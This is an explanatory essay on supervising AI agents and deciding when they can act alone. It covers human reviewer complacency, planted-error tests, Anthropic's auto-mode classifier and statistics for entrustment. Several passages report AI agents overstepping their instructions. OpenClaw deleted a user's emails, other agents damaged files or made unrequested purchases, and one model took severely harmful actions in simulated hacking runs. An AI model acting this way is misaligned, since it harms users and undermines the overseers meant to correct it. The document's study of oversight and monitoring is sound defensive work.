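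The student succeeded in 762 of 1,000 simulated trials and 22 of 30 trials on the physical robot. Using a program as the teacher avoids DAgger's largest practical problem, because a program can label as many situations as necessary without tiring. But somebody has to build a competent teacher first, and for doubtful refund claims the only competent teacher may be the clerk.

### A robot tutor that acts unless stopped

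In *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues (2019) tested the delay arrangement in two English primary schools. They call their method SPARC, for "supervised progressively autonomous robot competencies". A small humanoid robot helped children aged eight to ten with a touchscreen game about food webs. The children had to keep ten animals alive by moving each one to the plants or animals it eats.

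The robot could encourage or congratulate a child, repeat the rules, draw attention to something on the screen, or move an animal as a hint. It had 655 possible actions, counting each combination of animals and objects separately. It chose among them using 210 inputs, including each animal's energy, the distances between items and the time since the child last did something.

The robot's teacher was a psychology PhD student who knew little about machine learning and did not know what the study was testing. She later became a co-author. She first practised on two children. The researchers then reset the robot, so it began the study with no examples.

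At first, the teacher chose all the robot's actions on a tablet. She also marked which features of the game were relevant to each choice. If she moved a mouse towards some wheat, she could mark the mouse's energy and its distance from the wheat. The robot ignored the other inputs when it compared that example with later situations, which helps explain how it could learn from so few examples.

Once it had some examples, the robot started proposing actions. The teacher could confirm a proposal, cancel it or choose a different action. If she did nothing, the robot carried out the proposal after a short delay. It stored approved actions with a reward of 1 and cancelled ones with a reward of −1. For each new situation, it found the closest stored example of every action and used those examples' similarity and rewards to decide what to propose.

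Supervising the robot kept the teacher busy. A log of the first minute with the 23rd child records eight proposals from the robot. The teacher confirmed two, cancelled four by telling the robot to wait, and replaced two with hints. In one case, the robot chose a suitable action at the wrong moment. The teacher cancelled a congratulation, then ordered one herself a second and a half later, just after the child had fed another animal.

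### What the robot learned

Senft and colleagues divided 75 children into three groups of 25. The first group had a passive robot that gave instructions but no help during the game. The second had the robot while the teacher was training it, which took a little over three hours in total. The third had the trained robot working independently, with every proposal carried out automatically. Two adults stayed in the room but out of the children's view.

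The teacher tended to use different kinds of action at different times after a child fed an animal, and the independent robot learned this timing. For each of the five kinds of action common enough to compare, the data were about five to eight times more likely if the robot's timing matched the teacher's than if it differed.

The agent had not learned how often its supervisor used each kind of action. Its frequencies clearly differed from hers for four of the five kinds, and the result for the fifth was inconclusive. Senft and colleagues suspect that the cause is the learning method, which can use some stored examples much more often than others. An agent trained this way to handle refunds might recognise when to offer a discount but offer far too many.

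The children took a test before, during and after the game. On average, those with the passive robot gained 12% of the knowledge they had lacked at the start, compared with 11% for those with the supervised robot and 14% for those with the independent one. There was no meaningful difference between groups. Because the passive robot gave no help and its group did just as well, these results are not evidence that the independent robot taught as well as its teacher.

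The results from the game are better evidence. Children in both groups with an active robot discovered more of the correct links between animals and food than children with the passive one, and the two active groups did not differ. Children with the supervised robot also kept the animals alive for longer than those with the passive robot, but the evidence for the same effect with the independent robot was weaker. Senft and colleagues acknowledge that a hand-designed robot, or even one that acted at random, might have done as well. The study shows that a person without programming skills can teach a robot useful behaviour in an afternoon's worth of sessions, but it does not show that the behaviour depended on her particular skill.

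### Less effort without fewer corrections

The number of the robot's suggestions the teacher accepted, the number she refused, and the number of actions she started herself all stayed roughly constant over the 25 sessions. Senft and colleagues had expected her to accept more suggestions as the robot learned.

Her diary suggests why. In the third session she wrote, "I'm dismissing robot's suggestion more than I actually want to", and explained that she was cancelling everything to avoid inappropriate actions. From about the twelfth session she let the robot do more, but she never trusted it completely. She later wrote that controlling it had become "really easy", though she still tended to refuse valid suggestions.

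The teacher said her workload had fallen, and she had started typing notes on a laptop during sessions, though she may simply have become quicker at using the tablet. Senft and colleagues say the number of refusals stayed constant mainly because the robot made suggestions so often that she sometimes had no time to judge them.

This could have harmed the robot's learning as well as tiring its teacher. The robot treated every refusal as evidence that the action was wrong, even when she refused a good suggestion because she had no time to consider it. The acceptance rate is a poor measure of the robot's skill because it also depends on the teacher's trust and how much time she has.

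An earlier experiment seemed more encouraging. In *SPARC* (2015), Senft, Baxter and colleagues asked ten people from a robotics research group to supervise a robot that was helping a "child" sort pictures of happy and sad faces. A second robot played the child, so that everyone supervised the same behaviour. The supervised robot could only prompt the child, praise a correct answer, respond to a wrong one, or wait. It announced its choice, and the supervisor had three seconds to pick another.

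Each person supervised two robots for ten minutes each. One learned from the supervisor's choices, and the other always made random suggestions.

| Order | Robot | Actions in which the supervisor overruled the robot | Lightness of workload, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning robot first | Learning | 31% | 4.6 |
| | Random | 68% | 3.6 |
| Random robot first | Random | 50% | 3.8 |
| | Learning | 46% | 5.4 |

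The child robot performed about equally well with either helper, so Senft, Baxter and colleagues concluded that a learning robot achieved the same result with fewer interventions. The difference in interventions was clear only for people who supervised the learning robot first. For the others, it was four percentage points and could have been chance.

People who started with the random robot may also have been too lenient. A supervisor who always had one of the four actions in mind would overrule about three out of four random suggestions, but these people overruled only half. Some may have had no strong preference, but others were probably still learning the task and let poor suggestions through. A low intervention rate can therefore mean either that the agent is good or that its supervisor is unsure what to correct.

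The workload ratings, like the teacher's diary, show that effort and the number of interventions don't always change together. People who started with the random robot found the learning robot much less work, although they overruled it almost as often. Practice may explain part of this, because they supervised the learning robot second. But they also thought it made fewer errors, and correcting an agent may be less tiring when its suggestions make sense.

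The two studies also measured different things. The 2015 experiment compared a learning robot's suggestions with random ones, while the 2019 study tested for improvement from one session to the next. Choosing among four actions for a simulated child is much easier than choosing among 655 for real children, who sometimes waited on purpose or played frantically. The later result is the better guide to work with the public, though it comes from one teacher.

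Senft and colleagues want future teachers to have more control over how the robot learns. For the refund agent, the retailer could set an initial limit on suggestions per minute and let the clerk change it. She should also have a "skip" button beside "wrong". If she is too busy with customers to consider a suggestion, she can press "skip", and the agent will drop the suggestion without treating it as a mistake.

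## Keeping the supervisor attentive

Every arrangement in the Supervised phase depends on a person checking what the agent proposes. As the agent improves, she gains less by checking. If 96 of every 100 replies from the refund agent are right, a clerk who approves one without reading it is almost always right and saves a minute. After a few weeks, approving without reading can become a habit. The SPARC robot's teacher reacted to overload by refusing good suggestions, but a clerk with a queue of customers clears it faster by approving replies, including bad ones.

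The approval figures won't reveal the habit. What matters is the *catch rate*, the share of the agent's wrong actions that the supervisor stops. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 replies are wrong and the clerk never refuses a good one:

| Catch rate | Replies she approves | Wrong replies sent, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96.4% | 4 |
| 50% | 98.0% | 20 |
| 10% | 99.6% | 36 |

The agent would be storing wrong replies as approved examples, but a manager who saw approvals rise from 96% to nearly 100% would probably think the agent had improved.

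### A test with planted commands

For a long time, Claude Code asked users by default to approve commands and file changes. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced this default with an automated check on most of its subscription plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the evidence for the change, including a direct measurement of how often people catch problems.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

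Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. The automated check, a classifier built on a language model, blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed only six that testers had refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue within the session explains only part of the problem, since most testers missed the command even early on.

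The testers weren't working on their own code, and a wrong approval had no consequences for them. Some may have assumed, correctly, that a test environment held nothing worth protecting. Each tester saw a single planted command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people, and those who had got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. The planted commands were only text in a prompt, whereas an agent's real mistakes arise from the task and can look like sensible next steps. Anthropic commissioned the test, built the classifier and sells the product. The figures could well be different in an ordinary office, but they are hard to read as a sign that people were checking carefully.

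In real use, people approved 97% of requests for single actions. That alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most of the actions were probably harmless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before it started work, so they can disagree with it. But about 62% had at some time switched off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the sessions with the automated check.

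Users in this comparison chose their own mode, and they may have chosen manual approval for more dangerous work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who goes back to checking each step by hand whenever he works on live infrastructure. Anthropic recommends the same for high-stakes changes. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even when the reviewers are just as good. The comparison also leaves out every session that the safety systems did not flag, and the flagging may have worked differently in the two modes.

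### Why people stop looking

Psychologists found the same weakness in people who supervised much simpler machines. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft. They steered and managed fuel while an automatic system monitored the aircraft for malfunctions, and they had to notice any that it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse than the others at noticing malfunctions the system missed.

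Operators were very good at watching for malfunctions when that was their only task. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), also links complacency to manual tasks that compete for the operator's attention. A retailer's clerk who approves replies between telephone calls also has to divide her attention, so the retailer could give her separate time for reviewing.

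Complacency is close to *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. People with this bias overlook problems that the machine doesn't flag and follow its incorrect advice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the bias persists with new AI tools, though its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable.

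People often can't tell when they have stopped checking properly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people worked on six short programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic tests but broke a less obvious requirement. The participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. In the first round, they found and fixed the hidden defect in 10 of 36 cases. Across both rounds, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed it. The time they spent was more informative than their confidence. They averaged 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 when they didn't.

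The clearest sign of habituation in ordinary work comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The size of the submissions hardly changed, and the approval rate for human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same period.

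Reviewers may have become more lenient because the agents improved. Developers updated the agents during those months, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality. Reviewers who became more lenient also tended to comment less, which is consistent with habit, but better code needs fewer comments too. A team that sees this pattern in its own records can't tell whether habit or better code explains it without knowing how many errors its reviewers let through.

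### Whether supervisors lose their skill

An attentive supervisor still needs the skill to recognise a mistake. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, although the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If a clerk gets worse at judging claims because the agent now judges them, she is likely to catch fewer of its mistakes.

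Medicine offers some evidence on whether skill fades. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some hospitals use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before their centres introduced AI to 22.4% in the three months after.

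The study covered 1,443 procedures but was not randomized, so differences in patients or season may account for some of the fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of procedures in the first period and 27.2% in the last. The margin of error included a fall to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one.

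The two studies also differ in that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI is gone. That would be little help to the retailer, because the clerk works beside the agent every day and has to spot its mistakes while she is used to its help.

### Fewer decisions, and larger ones

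Asking the supervisor to review fewer actions can help keep them attentive. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares reviewing five actions a day with reviewing five hundred. A reviewer can read five carefully, but may approve a dangerous action among five hundred as quickly as the rest. The paper therefore treats attention as a limited budget. An attacker could try to exhaust it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes this risk, citing work at Google DeepMind.

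Asking less often isn't enough by itself. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

| How people gave permission | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
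|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Decided what a model passed on to them | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Set rules in advance for four kinds of action | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People who saw fewer prompts did not block more of the unrequested actions. Those who set rules chose "ask me" for 81% of them, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. But participants spent only about two minutes on their decisions, too little time to test what happens after hundreds of prompts. Some probably also wanted the extra help. When the assistant offered to call the airport to confirm a flight, 88% of the people who were asked to approve every action agreed.

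The prompt also has to show people what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. The refund agent should ask the clerk to approve "pay $38 to a customer whose claim we refused last week" instead of showing her a payment command.

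A plan combines many small decisions into one that is worth reading. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans, though someone may reject a plan because they have changed their mind about what they want. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners for *Waypoint* and found less careful habits. Six skimmed plans, limited their time on them or passed quickly through the review, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One had learned from repeated confirmations to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

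Felder and colleagues then built a tool that marks a plan's assumptions and lets the reader comment on each part. Sixteen developers used both this tool and the ordinary planning mode of a coding agent. With the tool, they made 15 requests about what the software should do and 20 about tests or evidence, compared with seven and six in the ordinary mode. They spent 18.0 minutes on review and revision, compared with 8.2 in the ordinary mode, but scored no better on a quiz about the plan and the code. None of the plans contained a planted error, so the study can't show whether developers catch more errors with the tool.

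Agents don't always follow an approved plan. They carried out 11 of the 18 checkable requests that developers had added to ordinary plans, and 31 of 33 with the new tool. Someone still needs to compare the finished work with the plan.

### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

The retailer can measure its clerk's catch rate the way Anthropic measured its testers'. It takes an old claim, changes the agent's reply so that it is wrong in a known way, and puts the altered reply in her queue. If she approves it, the system records the miss and sends nothing. She should know that these tests happen but not when, and she should hear the result soon afterwards. The system must also keep planted replies out of the agent's training examples.

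The result gives an estimate of the real errors that nobody saw. If c is the catch rate, then

errors missed ≈ errors stopped × (1 − c)/c

Suppose the clerk stops 60 wrong replies in a month and catches 60% of the planted ones. The agent probably made about 100 mistakes, and 40 reached customers. This estimate works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones, so the retailer should copy mistakes that the agent has actually made. The retailer also needs to plant enough of them. If the clerk catches 10 out of 20, her true rate could easily be from 30% to 70%. If she catches 50 out of 100, the range narrows to 40% to 60%.

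*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) recommends a similar test for the companies that build the most advanced models. They would plant flaws throughout their agents' work, such as a code change with a backdoor, and count those that both the automatic monitors and the staff missed. Testing the whole system matters at these companies because, by the paper's estimate, less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review.

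Planted errors may also improve attention. After participants finished their first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed them how their solutions had performed. The share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second. Practice may explain some of this increase, since every participant saw the results. The effect of a single failure may be brief. Participants fixed half of the hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The sample is small, but it supports testing frequently rather than once a year.

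### Rotation and work by hand

Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, so that nobody checks too much of the agents' work, and having a second person look at long runs of approvals. They did not test either idea. Rotation could send work to reviewers who don't yet know the agents' usual mistakes. A firm can find long runs of approvals only if it keeps records, and *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that only 20% of the developers it studied logged or audited their agents' actions.

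Giving the work back to the supervisor from time to time has better support. The psychology paper *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* gives this as an example of how to prevent complacency and describes the evidence on prevention as well established. The clerk could handle claims without the agent for an hour a day, which would also give the agent new demonstrations that its own suggestions had not influenced. It is less certain that this would preserve her skill, because the Polish doctors were still doing many procedures without AI when their detection rate fell.

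### Letting software check first

An automated check can review the five-hundredth action as thoroughly as the first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such check, a classifier. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead at once, as do edits inside the project. A fast filter flags any other action that might be dangerous, and a slower step reasons about the flagged ones. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

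In an early test, the complete classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone dangerously beyond its instructions. In the cases it let through, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic accepts that using the classifier may be a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully.

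Suppose a firm has a person review every action such a classifier flags, and 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. The classifier flags about eight of those and 40 harmless ones. The reviewer reads about 48 actions instead of 10,000, and about one in six is dangerous, so she has a reason to pay attention. About two dangerous actions go through unreviewed.

The reviewer can still undo the benefit of flagging by approving the flagged actions. In Yan's experiment, the model passed all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. The prompts described each action in the same neutral words that the other groups saw. A prompt that gave the reason for the flag might have worked better. *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests testing whether previews of an action's effects lead to closer review.

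### What the agent would no longer learn

If a classifier approves most of the agent's actions, the agent receives fewer corrections from the expert and may learn what the classifier allows instead of what the expert would have done. A classifier that checks for danger, for example, doesn't assess whether a customer with a broken kettle should get a refund or a replacement.

But an agent can learn little from approvals clicked out of habit. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver instead of a real preference. An agent that treats them as the expert's answers learns mainly that its own proposals were right. The automated check also depends on people. Anthropic collected its 52 real test cases from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

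That reply is convincing for dangerous actions, which are rare and which people in Anthropic's test mostly missed, but weaker for the quality of ordinary decisions. If the clerk sees only flagged claims, the agent gets her judgement on strange cases but not on the everyday ones that make up most of its work. The retailer can let software stop suspicious payments and still give her a random sample of ordinary claims to decide with the agent's suggestion hidden. If she decides one in ten of the year's 30,000 claims this way, the agent gets about 3,000 considered answers instead of a click on every claim.

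## Deciding whether the agent is ready to act alone

After a few months of supervised work, the refund agent has a good record, and the retailer would like to stop paying clerks to check every reply. Before examining that record in detail, the retailer should write down which tasks it might hand over, what counts as a failure in each, how much a failure costs, what failure rate it will accept, and who decides. If it leaves these until afterwards, people will be tempted to define failure in a way that lets the agent pass.

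As with confidence thresholds, the break-even failure rate is the cost of a check divided by the cost of a failure. A check takes a minute of the clerk's time, which costs about 83 cents. If a wrong decision about a kettle costs $20, the break-even rate is 1 in 24. If the agent also changes the bank account that a refund goes to, and sending money to a stranger costs $830, the break-even rate for those changes is 1 in 1,000. The agent currently gets 1 reply in 25 wrong. That error rate is just low enough for decisions about kettles, but it is 40 times too high for changes to bank accounts.

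Some failures can't sensibly be assigned a monetary value, such as revealing a customer's new address to a violent former partner. The retailer should not give the agent any access to customers' addresses, rather than set an acceptable rate for such failures.

The clerks know the agent's habits best, but they may lose work if it is approved to work alone. The manager whose budget pays for the checking has a financial reason to approve it. It is better for someone who will have to answer for the agent's failures to decide, after hearing the clerks' evidence. California's regulators make this decision for driverless cars, issuing permits in stages.

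### How hospitals hand over work

Hospitals make the same decision about trainee doctors. Olle ten Cate, an education researcher in Utrecht, proposed organising it around *entrustable professional activities*, which are pieces of work, such as leading a ward round, that a supervisor can hand over one at a time. For each activity, the trainee has one of five levels of supervision:

1. The trainee may be present but may not do the work.
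2. The trainee does it with the supervisor in the room.
3. The trainee does it with the supervisor close enough to come quickly.
4. The trainee does it unsupervised.
5. The trainee may supervise more junior trainees who are doing it.

The levels describe what the supervisor does rather than how skilled the trainee is. *A collective case study of supervision and competence judgments* distinguishes two ways of using such scales. A supervisor can look back at a case and report how much help the trainee needed. At one extreme, she did the whole procedure herself, and at the other, she "didn't need to be there". She can also look ahead and say what the trainee should be allowed to do next time, which is harder because the next patient may be different.

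*Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* gives the example of a supervisor who might let a senior student question a 29-year-old woman with a cough unsupervised, then judge the student's work from the report. If the patient is a 49-year-old man who also has chest pain, the supervisor has to reconsider. Supervisors often make these daily decisions without stating their reasons, and the needs of the service often influence the decisions. The retailer should watch for this too, since a long queue in December could push it to let the agent work alone without evidence that it can.

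*Ward rounds in internal medicine*, which tested a checklist for observing trainees, found no agreed standard in medicine for when a trainee can be entrusted with a task. The checklist gives no clear threshold between the five levels. The paper lists factors that influence the decision to entrust a task, including the trainee, the supervisor, the task, the context, and the relationship between trainee and supervisor.

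Most of this structure carries over to agents. The retailer can decide task by task, define each level by what the clerk will do, and treat a $900 refrigerator differently from a $30 kettle. But the working relationship is a poor guide to whether an agent is ready. A supervisor who has worked with a trainee for a year has some idea whether the trainee will ask for help when she needs it. A clerk may feel the same about an agent after a year of good replies, as Summer Yue presumably did before OpenClaw started deleting her emails, but the clerk has much less reason to. An agent can also build up thousands of recorded cases of one task, far more than most trainees, so the retailer can rely more on counts from those records.

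### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose the agent has changed refund accounts n times without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that would produce a record this clean only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If an agent handles n cases in a row without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Drug researchers call this the rule of three and use it when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the agent needs about 3,000 cases in a row without a failure. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the agent needs about 4,600.

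If the agent fails once, the calculation has to include the chance of exactly one failure:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05, so p ≈ 4.7/n

The number of cases needed for 95% confidence therefore rises with each failure:

| Failures in the trial | To show a rate below 1 in 100 | Below 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| One | 470 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| Two | 630 | 6,300 | 63,000 |

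The retailer should choose the number of cases before it starts. If it plans for 3,000, sees one failure and carries on to 4,700, it gives the agent a second chance to pass. An agent with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would then pass almost 8% of the time instead of 5%.

A good agent can also fail the trial. An agent that fails an average of once in 3,000 cases, a third of the rate the retailer allows, has only a 37% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a failure. If the retailer wants such an agent to pass most of the time, it needs a longer trial that allows for a few failures.

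The refund desk handles 30,000 claims a year, so it takes about five weeks to reach 3,000. But if only one claim in 50 involves a change of bank account, it would take five years to reach 3,000 of those. For rare tasks where mistakes are costly, it is often cheaper to keep checking the agent's work than to prove that it doesn't need checking.

### When 3,000 cases count for less

The calculation assumes the trial cases resemble those the agent will handle later. A trial in January may consist mostly of easy claims for unwanted gifts. If only 60 of the 3,000 claims are warranty disputes and the agent handles all 60 correctly, the upper limit for them is 3/60, or 5%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same use of the rule for age and gender subgroups in drug trials. The retailer should work out a separate limit for each kind of claim that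 could go wrong in its own way, and collect more trial cases of the difficult kinds.

It also assumes that the cases are independent. Thirty tasks of 100 steps each don't provide 3,000 independent cases, because one early mistake can spoil all the steps that follow. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) warns that error margins calculated from individual steps in his results are too narrow, because every step in a run shares the run's outcome.

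Claims can be linked in less obvious ways, for example when they concern the same faulty batch of kettles. For groups of m similar cases, a standard correction is

effective number of cases = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

where r is the correlation between outcomes within a group, from 0 for independent cases to 1 for cases that always succeed or fail together. If 3,000 claims come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about 545 independent claims, and the upper limit rises from 0.1% to about 0.55%.

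Finally, the evidence applies only to the version of the agent that produced it. If the supplier replaces the model after 2,900 clean cases, the retailer can't just add another 100. Even versions from the same company can differ greatly. In a simulated hacking exercise that Anthropic ran in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 33%. An update can also make an agent worse. Changing the agent's instructions or tools raises the same problem, though a small change may need only a smaller trial of what it could have affected.

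### Agreement with the supervisor is not accuracy

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm whenever a trial reports none. In the Supervised phase, the clerk does most of the checking for mistakes, so the agent's record shows how often she agreed with the agent. She may have approved a wrong reply without reading it, or rejected a good one.

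Her catch rate on planted errors, c, corrects the record:

true number of errors ≈ number caught ÷ c

Suppose a supervisor checks the agent's replies to 5,000 claims and stops 40 wrong ones. If she caught 50 of 100 errors planted to test her, the agent probably made about 80 mistakes, an error rate of 1.6% rather than the 0.8% suggested by the 40 alone. Her true catch rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, so the number of mistakes could easily be between 67 and 100, even before allowing for chance variation in how many she stopped.

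The correction matters just as much when she has caught no errors. If c is her catch rate, a clean record of n cases puts an upper limit of 3/(c × n) on the agent's error rate. At a catch rate of 50%, the retailer needs 6,000 clean cases to show an error rate below 1 in 1,000. At 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused a planted dangerous command, it needs about 22,000.

Dividing by c doesn't help with errors the clerk would never recognise. If she wrongly believes the warranty excludes cracks, she will approve every wrong refusal of a cracked kettle, and the agent may have learned the mistake from her. Her catch rate for that error is zero, so supervising more cases won't reveal it. Suppose the clerk is right about 95% of claims and the agent agrees with her on 97%. If the agent was wrong every time they disagreed, its accuracy could be as low as 92%, and if it was right every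 time, as high as 98%.

To find out which, the retailer needs someone else's judgement. A senior colleague can decide a random sample of claims without seeing what the clerk or the agent chose, and then investigate the differences. This is expensive, but a few hundred claims are enough to detect common errors.

Complaints are a weaker check because customers who receive money by mistake rarely complain. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point about burglary. If 99% of a city's people report no burglaries, burglary is probably rare there, but the same answer from only 10% of them is much weaker evidence.

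### Running silently beside the expert

One way to avoid the clerk's influence is to have the agent decide live claims without showing anyone its decisions. The clerk works as usual, and the retailer later compares her decisions with the agent's. Hospitals call this a *silent trial* or shadow mode. The agent's hidden decisions can't harm customers or sway the clerk.

Silent trials can reveal serious faults that tests on old data miss. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicted which infants with swollen kidneys had an obstruction. Its developers measured its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen infant with an obstruction above a randomly chosen infant without one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.90 in development but 0.50 in the silent trial. The patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all changed. After the developers corrected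 for these changes, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial data.

Hospitals do not yet have a standard way to run silent trials. A worldwide review, described in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), found huge variation in how researchers ran them and what they measured. Some used measures with no clinical value, and others reported the bare minimum and gave no details of how the model performed in a clinic. Melissa McCradden, one of the reviewers, wants silent trials to become mandatory. Hospitals have good reason to test models locally, since a model that works in one hospital may fail in another, but requiring trials would achieve little if a poor one were enough to comply.

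A silent trial also can't show what happens once people start acting on the agent's answers. *AI as an intervention* therefore treats it as a step towards randomised trials that measure patients' outcomes. Silent running tests an agent's single decisions well, but it hides the compounding errors that ruin long tasks. If the agent would have opened the wrong customer's order at step three, the clerk still opens the right one, so nobody sees what the agent would have done at step four after its mistake.

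Supervised records show the consequences of the agent's actions until the clerk intervenes. A simulation lets the agent carry its mistakes through to the end, and it can supply rare cases on demand. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends testing a system on deliberately difficult inputs, such as scans distorted by metal implants, before it affects care. But developers can only simulate problems they have thought of, and 500 variations on one fraud are closer to one independent case than to 500.

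The retailer could first use a simulation to look for dangerous failures, then a silent trial to measure how well the agent makes ordinary decisions on the real mix of claims, and then supervised work to observe whole tasks from start to finish. The retailer would learn something from a failure at any stage, but a pass would be evidence only about what that stage could test.

### Asking the agent whether it is ready

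An agent that could reliably detect when it had learned enough would save much of this work. *AI2T* (Weitekamp, Harpstead and Koedinger, 2024) describes an agent that comes close in a narrow field. A teacher shows the agent how to solve a few arithmetic problems, then grades its attempts at new ones. The agent infers the rules and uses them to run tutoring software for students. It shows a certainty score beside each step it proposes, from −100% (certainly wrong) to 100% (certainly right).

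The certainty score comes from a learning method called STAND, which keeps many rules that fit the teacher's examples instead of picking one. Suppose every example so far fits both "carry a 1 when the column adds up to 10 or more" and "carry a 1 when the top digit is above 4". If the next column is 3 + 8, the two rules disagree, so the score is low. STAND then drops the rule that doesn't match the teacher's answer.

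Ten people each taught an AI2T agent addition and then fractions, stopping when they believed it would solve any new problem correctly. The researchers then tested each agent on 100 new problems. Eight of the ten agents were perfect at addition, but only five of the ten were perfect at fractions. Two of the others scored about 40% on fractions because their teachers had made mistakes during training.

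Only five participants noticed the certainty scores. Of the four who used them to decide when to stop, three trained perfect agents in both subjects, compared with two of the other six. The groups are too small to show that the scores caused the difference, but one user said they would "definitely" have stopped earlier without the scores. Even an agent that solves 100 test problems perfectly could have an error rate of up to 3%.

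Teachers may also stop teaching too early because they misjudge what the agent has understood. In an experiment in *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026), teachers earned a bonus for ending a lesson as soon as the agent had learned a rule. Feedback designed around what the teacher probably believed about the agent reduced attempts to stop too early, but the effect was marginally significant.

In *STAND* (Weitekamp, Smith and colleagues, 2024), the method also learned when to apply rules in VAL, an agent that people teach by explaining how to break tasks into steps. On artificial data, the predictions it made with 100% certainty were right 99.71% of the time. That is impressive for a method that learns from at most 100 examples, but one error in about 345 predictions is still too many for changing bank accounts. The scores also depend on correct teaching and a suitable set of possible rules.

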